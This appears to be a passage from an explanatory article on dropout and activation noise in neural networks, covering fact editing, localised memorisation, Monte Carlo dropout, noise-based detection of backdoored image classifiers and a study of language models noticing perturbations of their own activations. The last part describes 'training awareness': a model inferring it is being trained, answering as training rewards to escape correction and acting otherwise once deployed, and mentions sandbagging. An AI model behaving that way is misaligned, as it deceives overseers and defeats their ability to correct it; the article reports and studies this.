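| MEND | About 0.992 to 0.997 | Slightly higher without dropout after enough pretraining (*p* < 0.0001) |
| ReFT | About 0.92 to 0.94 | Not significant |

With MEND, the success rates of the two versions of BERT differ by at most about five edits in a thousand. Even if that difference is statistically significant, it is so small that the choice of dropout rate would hardly matter to someone who wants to correct facts in a model.

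One proposed hypothesis is that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change. The researchers did not count copies or locate where the models stored the facts. An edit could plausibly fail if it changed one copy and left another intact. However, MEND starts from the gradient, which reaches every copy when the readout is additive, so duplicates would not necessarily interfere with it. The model without dropout also had lower loss, which may itself have made it easier to edit.

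The ReFT result is inconclusive. Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that ReFT is less affected by how far apart a model stores its knowledge, because it works in a separate subspace. That may be true, but their hypothesis is then compatible with both a difference for one method and no difference for the other. Joint ablation, which removes several components together, would be a more direct test. If dropout creates copies of facts, the effect of joint ablation should exceed the sum of the components' separate effects by more in a model trained with dropout than in one trained without it. Liu, Bauer and Manning released their pretrained models, so other researchers could run this test.

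### Using masks to confine memorised examples

Random masks encourage a network to spread information out, but masks chosen in advance can concentrate it. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) examined where ordinary image classifiers memorise individual training examples. Memorisation was not confined to the last few layers. It often depended on a small set of neurons, which could be spread over several layers and so would be hard to find and remove.

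The paper then introduced example-tied dropout, which determines in advance which neurons can store memorised information. Generalisation neurons are active for every training example. The rest are memorisation neurons, and each training example has its own fixed set of them, active only when that example is in the batch.

The fixed assignment removes the need for copies, because an example's own neurons are always available when the network trains on it. Few other examples change those neurons' weights. If each memorisation neuron were assigned to one example in a thousand, only 50 images in a dataset of 50,000 would affect its weights, while all 50,000 would affect those of a generalisation neuron.

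To test the method, the experiment included training images with wrong labels, which a network can usually reproduce only by memorising them. After training, the researchers switched off all the memorisation neurons:

| Dataset | Accuracy on wrong labels, all neurons active | Memorisation neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 3% |

Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only slightly. Most of those the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, and it had presumably memorised them too.

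This ablation is more informative than one that changes nothing, because a drop from 100% to 0.1% means no other part of the network could reproduce the wrong labels. But the remaining neurons could still hold traces of those labels that are too weak to determine the answer, and further training might bring them back.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the same principle to language models. Each text sequence activates the shared neurons and its own assigned set of memorisation neurons. In standard training, the loss on a memorised sequence repeatedly fell when the model trained on it and rose again when the model trained on other text. The assigned neurons are active less often, so what they store is protected from being overwritten, and memorisation builds up in them faster than in standard training. The paper also derives an upper limit on how much the shared neurons memorise. This limit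 depends on the fraction of neurons that are masked.

Both methods must be used from the start of training, so they cannot locate information in an existing model. They also separate information by the example or sequence it came from. The shared neurons would probably learn a fact that appears in many different documents, because it would be useful for all of them. Removing the memorisation neurons would then leave that fact in place.

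## Adding noise to a trained model

A researcher can add random noise to a trained model by masking or jittering many activations at once, then repeat the forward pass with new random draws and record how often the output changes. Unlike ablation, which removes chosen components, this method doesn't require selecting any beforehand. The weights stay fixed, so these experiments test only stability under perturbation.

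### How far activations can move

Suppose a classifier's last hidden layer has a single unit with activation *a* and no ReLU. The three classes get scores of 0, *a* − 1 and −*a* − 1, so class 1 wins whenever *a* is between −1 and 1. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs *a*, class 1 still wins with these probabilities:

| Noise (σ) | Input with *a* = 0 | Input with *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
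| 0.2 | 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 68% | 54% |
| 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Under weak noise, the model's output depends on whether the input is in the middle of the class or near its edge. Under strong noise, the input hardly matters, and the model predicts classes 2 and 3 about half the time each because of how its weights divide the activation space.

In a real layer, random noise also falls mostly outside the directions that affect the output. With 5,000 units and σ = 0.1, the noise moves the representation about 7 in total, but typically only 0.1 along any one direction chosen in advance. An output can therefore stay the same after a large random movement and still change after a much smaller one along the direction of a feature it depends on.

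### Monte Carlo dropout

The best-known use of noise in a finished model is to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training and running the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, measures the uncertainty. In the two-unit network, the four masks gave outputs of 0, 4, 6 and 10, so the prediction would be 5 with a standard deviation of 3.6.

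The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about a model's weights as a probability distribution called the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and weight decay approximately fits the distribution of randomly masked networks to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions. Under this interpretation, each mask gives one plausible network, and the networks should disagree where the data don't determine the answer.

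In one of their tests, networks learned the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extrapolated it. For a date far beyond the data, the ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was no better, but the spread was much wider. In another test, they rotated an image of a 1 step by step and gave each version to a digit classifier. The predicted digit changed to 5 and then to 7, and for some images in between, the probability of the winning class varied so much over 100 passes that a single pass could have given a confident wrong answer.

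The main objection is that the spread does not shrink as the network sees more data, as a posterior should. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) shows this for a very simple network. Suppose *K* units with equal contributions have to learn one number from measurements that average $\bar y$. Minimising the expected squared error under dropout gives an output with standard deviation

$$\bar y\,\frac{\sqrt{\lambda/K}}{1+\lambda/K},\qquad \lambda=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

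The number of measurements does not appear in the formula, and neither does their scatter. If the measurements average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the dropout rate is 0.5, the results are:

| Measurements | Standard error of their average | Dropout spread, 10 units | Dropout spread, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.87 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.87 | 0.99 |

A hundred times more data makes the average ten times more precise but doesn't change the spread that dropout produces. Doubling the value of every measurement would double that spread.

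*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves the related result that, for any network architecture, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The paper itself calls this result "somewhat contrived", since exact copies contain no new information. The example above is more damaging because its additional measurements are new.

A practitioner could lower the dropout rate as the dataset grows, but would then have to decide how fast. Many instead choose the rate that gives the best accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a grid of settings, found the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, and used 12.5%. By the linear variance formula, the same weights would give a spread 1.6 times as large at 18% as at 8%, so choosing the rate by accuracy leaves the size of the reported uncertainty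 partly arbitrary.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues also object to the shape of the distribution. A model with 10 weights has only 1,024 masked versions, each made by setting some of the fitted weights to zero. In their regression example, none of these was the true model, so the true model had zero probability. Any finite collection of networks is likely to have this problem, including an ensemble of separately trained ones. A criticism more specific to dropout is that the method determines where the masked versions lie, regardless of which other weights are plausible given the data.

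Even a badly scaled spread could be useful if it were larger for unfamiliar inputs. But in the carbon dioxide test, the spread grew far from the data in ReLU networks and stayed bounded in tanh networks. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the different Gaussian processes that the two kinds of network approximate. The variance formula suggests a simpler explanation: dropout noise is proportional to the activations, which can grow without limit in a ReLU network but not in a tanh network. The spread may therefore reflect how large the activations are, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

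### Noise as a probe of image classifiers

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) used noise to study how training had changed a network. They added Gaussian noise after every activation function in image classifiers, usually ran each image 1,000 times, and counted how often each class won. They defined an image's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the network's original answer wins at most half the time. In the one-unit example, escape noise is 1.48 for the input at 0 and 1.20 for the input at 0.8. The second input is five times closer to the nearest boundary, but its escape noise is only a fifth lower, so escape noise is not simply the distance to the boundary.

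It took more noise to change the predicted label of a typical image than that of an unusual one. A typical horse from CIFAR-10 kept its label at σ = 0.2, while an odd-looking one was soon misclassified as a bird or an aeroplane as the noise increased. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, escape noise correlated strongly with two established measures of how typical an image is for its class. One of them, the memorisation score, requires training many networks, because it compares networks trained with and without the image, whereas escape noise requires only one.

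Ren and colleagues also trained networks on data with some random labels. The average escape noise fell as the share of random labels rose. A network that has to memorise arbitrary labels probably divides its activation space into small regions, so even weak noise can push an activation out of its region. When the researchers added noise to the input images or the weights instead, they found no consistent relationship.

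In a further experiment, they removed all images of one class and gave its label to half the images of another, so nothing visible separated the two classes. As the noise on the activations increased, images of the remaining class moved steadily towards the reassigned label. Noise on the inputs or weights did not have this effect. The activation noise may have erased the memorised distinction between the labels before it erased what the images had in common.

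Escape noise depends on the scale of the activations, so comparisons between networks need some caution. Doubling the one-unit classifier's activation and halving its readout weights would leave its function unchanged but raise its escape noise for the central input from 1.48 to 2.97. Ren and colleagues tested whether escape noise just tracks confidence by following one network through training. It does not, since the network's average confidence rose steadily while its escape noise hardly changed. Activation scale could still contribute to a difference in escape noise between two separately trained networks.

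Ren and colleagues proved that each layer's activations in a ReLU network split into a part that is proportional to σ and does not depend on the input, and a remainder that stays bounded as σ grows. When the noise is strong, the first part dominates, and the predictions follow a distribution that depends on the model and the kind of noise but not on the image. The last row of the table for the one-unit classifier shows an example.

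Ren and colleagues used this to examine backdoored models, which an attacker has trained to predict a target class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. Under strong noise and without the trigger, the backdoored models predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs, while the predictions of normal models remained spread over many classes. This held for five kinds of attack and three combinations of network and dataset. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the predictions first concentrated on the target class and then spread out again at higher noise levels. The method might therefore miss backdoors in transformers. They did not test language models.

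### Dropout tolerance and unfamiliar questions

*Polysemantic Dropout* applies a similar idea to specialised language models. It hypothesises that such a model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly than other knowledge, so changing its answers to familiar questions should require removing more neurons. The paper defines a layer's dropout tolerance for a question as the smallest fraction of neurons whose removal changes the answer.

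The procedure ranks the 30 neurons that are most active at the end of the model's answer and removes them in steps of five, whereas ordinary dropout chooses neurons at random. After each step, it uses a version of GPT-4o to check whether the new answer still means the same. The question's tolerance is how much dropout it takes to change the meaning. The procedure converts this tolerance into a p-value by comparing it with the tolerances for a set of familiar questions. If 95% of familiar questions tolerate more dropout than the new one, its p-value is about 0.05. The method averages the p-values from three layers, with a correction, and flags the question if the result falls below a threshold. If familiar questions all come independently from the same distribution, the threshold also limits the share of false alarms.

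The experiments used a model specialised in eye medicine and one specialised in mental health. The unfamiliar questions came from a collection about COVID-19 and from Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Score | Eye model, COVID / exams | Mental health model, COVID / exams |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance in layer 7 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| p-value in layer 7 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
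| Combined p-value, three layers | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.96 |

The difference between the first two rows is puzzling, because converting a score into a p-value against a fixed set of familiar questions preserves the order of the questions, apart from ties, and AUC depends only on that order. Something else must differ between the two calculations, possibly the treatment of questions whose answers never changed. In layer 22 of the eye model, removing all 30 neurons left 44% of answers to familiar questions unchanged, so those questions had no p-value for that layer. The first row is the more direct test of the hypothesis, and its result for the eye model is close to chance.

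The format of the questions could also explain part of the detector's success. Of the questions whose answers changed most easily, 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after more than 30 neurons were removed. The exam questions were all multiple-choice, so low tolerance might indicate a multiple-choice question rather than an unfamiliar subject. Even a real difference in tolerance would not show redundancy, because an answer also stays the same when the removed neurons are ones it never depended on.

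### Whether language models notice the noise

Noise can leave a trace inside a model even when the output stays the same. In April 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested whether language models can report such a disturbance, in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. The study, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, covers four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

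Each model received two sentences of about 15 tokens. While it processed one of them, the researchers applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the outputs of every attention and MLP block. They then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed, without mentioning dropout or noise. They took the most likely next token as the answer, so the model could not reason first.

With strong enough perturbations, all four models chose the right sentence about 80% of the time or more, and both Qwen models reached 100%. Most models reached up to 90% even when the sentences were three tokens long. Olmo 3.1 scored below chance with weak perturbations only because it tended to answer "neither".

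A perturbation might make a model choose the perturbed sentence regardless of the question. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues used pairs of sentences on different topics, perturbed one, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The perturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. All the models scored 100% until the perturbation became too strong.

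The two experiments together define a range of strengths for each model. It starts where the answers about the perturbation first depart from chance and ends where accuracy on the easy questions first drops below 95%:

| Model | Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.011 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.66 |
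| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.105 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

Detection may be unreliable at the lower end of a range. For Llama, the range for Gaussian noise is so narrow that the control provides little evidence of whether that model located the noise. The noise values are also hard to compare between models because their activations may differ in size.

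The control rules out a general bias towards the perturbed sentence, but the model could still reach the right answer indirectly. Perturbing a sentence may affect later layers in the same way as garbled text, and the model could then pick the odder of the two sentences without any specific access to its own activations. Corrupting the text itself and asking the same question would help to distinguish this from specific access.

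### Naming the perturbation

Telling dropout from Gaussian noise is much harder. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed a single sentence and asked which of the two they had applied. Without examples, only the larger Qwen model showed a signal, and its strong preference for the answer "dropout" makes the numbers hard to read:

| Strength within the range | Correct when dropout was applied | Correct when noise was applied | Average |
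|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 96.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| Highest | 99.2% | 15.5% | 57.4% |

Overall accuracy is therefore only slightly better than chance, even at the highest strength. But assuming the model always chose one of the two options, it answered "noise" in 15.5% of the noise trials and only 0.8% of the dropout trials, so its "noise" answers were usually right. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", between which the model had almost no initial preference, it correctly identified noise in 89.6% of trials at the highest strength. Unrelated pairs of labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", did not produce the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence of a link between the perturbations and their names, but only in one of the four models.

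Examples helped. Before the test sentence, the researchers showed the models up to nine pairs of perturbed sentences, each with its correct label. After nine pairs, the larger Qwen model averaged above 70% over all combinations of strengths, and the smaller one did about as well. Llama and Olmo improved only modestly. The average hides large differences between the combinations:

| Strengths after nine pairs | Qwen3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
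|---|---|---|
| Both lowest | 52.1% | 49.5% |
| Strongest dropout, weakest noise | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Weakest dropout, strongest noise | 88.8% | 96.4% |
| Both highest | 67.1% | 72.6% |

The models did best when one perturbation was much stronger than the other, so they could often have learned to tell strong from weak. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that strength cannot fully explain the results, since accuracy was also above chance when both perturbations were strong. But two perturbations at the top of their ranges may not be equally noticeable, so a difference in strength could have contributed there too.

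They also swapped the labels in the examples, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". With one pair of examples, the larger Qwen model learned the correct labels better than the swapped ones at most strengths, by up to 21 percentage points, suggesting that it already associated the words with the right perturbations. But the choice between "rotation" and "permutation", neither of which was correct, also changed its accuracy by up to 16 points. The correct labels did not help the other models. Llama did slightly worse with them at every combination of strengths, and the smaller Qwen model did up to 22 points worse when dropout was strong and noise weak.

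### Training awareness and introspection

Fornasiere and colleagues are concerned that a model could infer from dropout that it is being trained, because developers use dropout mainly in training. Some methods add Gaussian noise after training, for instance to expose a model that deliberately underperforms. A model that recognised training could give the answer that training rewards, even if it preferred another, and so avoid an update that would change its preference. It could then give its preferred answer once in use. The researchers call such recognition "training awareness", by analogy with evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

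None of their experiments tested whether a model would act on such a signal. According to the models' technical reports, none of the four was trained with dropout or Gaussian noise, so the larger Qwen model apparently did not learn to link the words to the perturbations from exposure to them. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether models trained with dropout would recognise it more easily.

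The practical risk seems limited for now. Where developers still use dropout in pretraining, the usual rate of about 0.1 is below the 0.14 at which the larger Qwen model first detected it, though the smaller Qwen model and Llama detected lower rates. Dropout in training also affects the whole text, which leaves no undisturbed sentence for comparison. A developer could remove the signal by training without dropout, and Fornasiere and colleagues point out that it is much easier to remove than the cues behind evaluation awareness.

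Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this introspection. The debate began with steering experiments. As Fornasiere and colleagues recount, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 could identify a concept after he added its direction to the model's activations, and later work extended the finding to an open model. Critics question whether such answers show that the model recognised a change in its own state. Adding the direction for "ocean" also makes a model more likely to write "ocean", so the right answer may be a direct effect of the steering.

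Random noise largely avoids this problem because it does not point towards any particular word. The detection results are therefore harder to dismiss, but they do not establish what the models are doing. A thermostat's reading also depends on its internal state, and few people would call that introspection. Showing introspection would require evidence that a model represents the disturbance as a fact about itself rather than as a property of the sentence.

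### Noise tolerance and the correctness of an interpretation

The LawZero experiments show that a model's behaviour can stay stable while its representations change. The Qwen models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, even at strengths where they still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. A probe that reads the disturbed activations might therefore fail at strengths where the model still answers most easy questions correctly.

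A representation can also survive noise when a researcher has misinterpreted it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for every picture of a dog in a sample and 0 for the rest, and a researcher labels it "dog". The unit actually responds to grass, which appears in all the dog pictures and no others. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 2.5, the unit still gives the right reading 99.4% of the time. The figure would be the same if the unit detected dogs, so adding noise can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, the researcher needs pictures of dogs indoors and of grass without dogs.

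An interpretation can also pass a noise test because the model's output does not depend on the feature, so disturbing the feature leaves the output unchanged. Noise tolerance can also indicate a strong bias in the model, as in the backdoored classifiers, where the prediction that best withstood strong noise was the one the attacker had planted.

Fragile representations can also be interpreted correctly. The networks trained on random labels had learned those labels, and it would be accurate to describe the labels as memorised, even though weak noise was enough to change the networks' answers.
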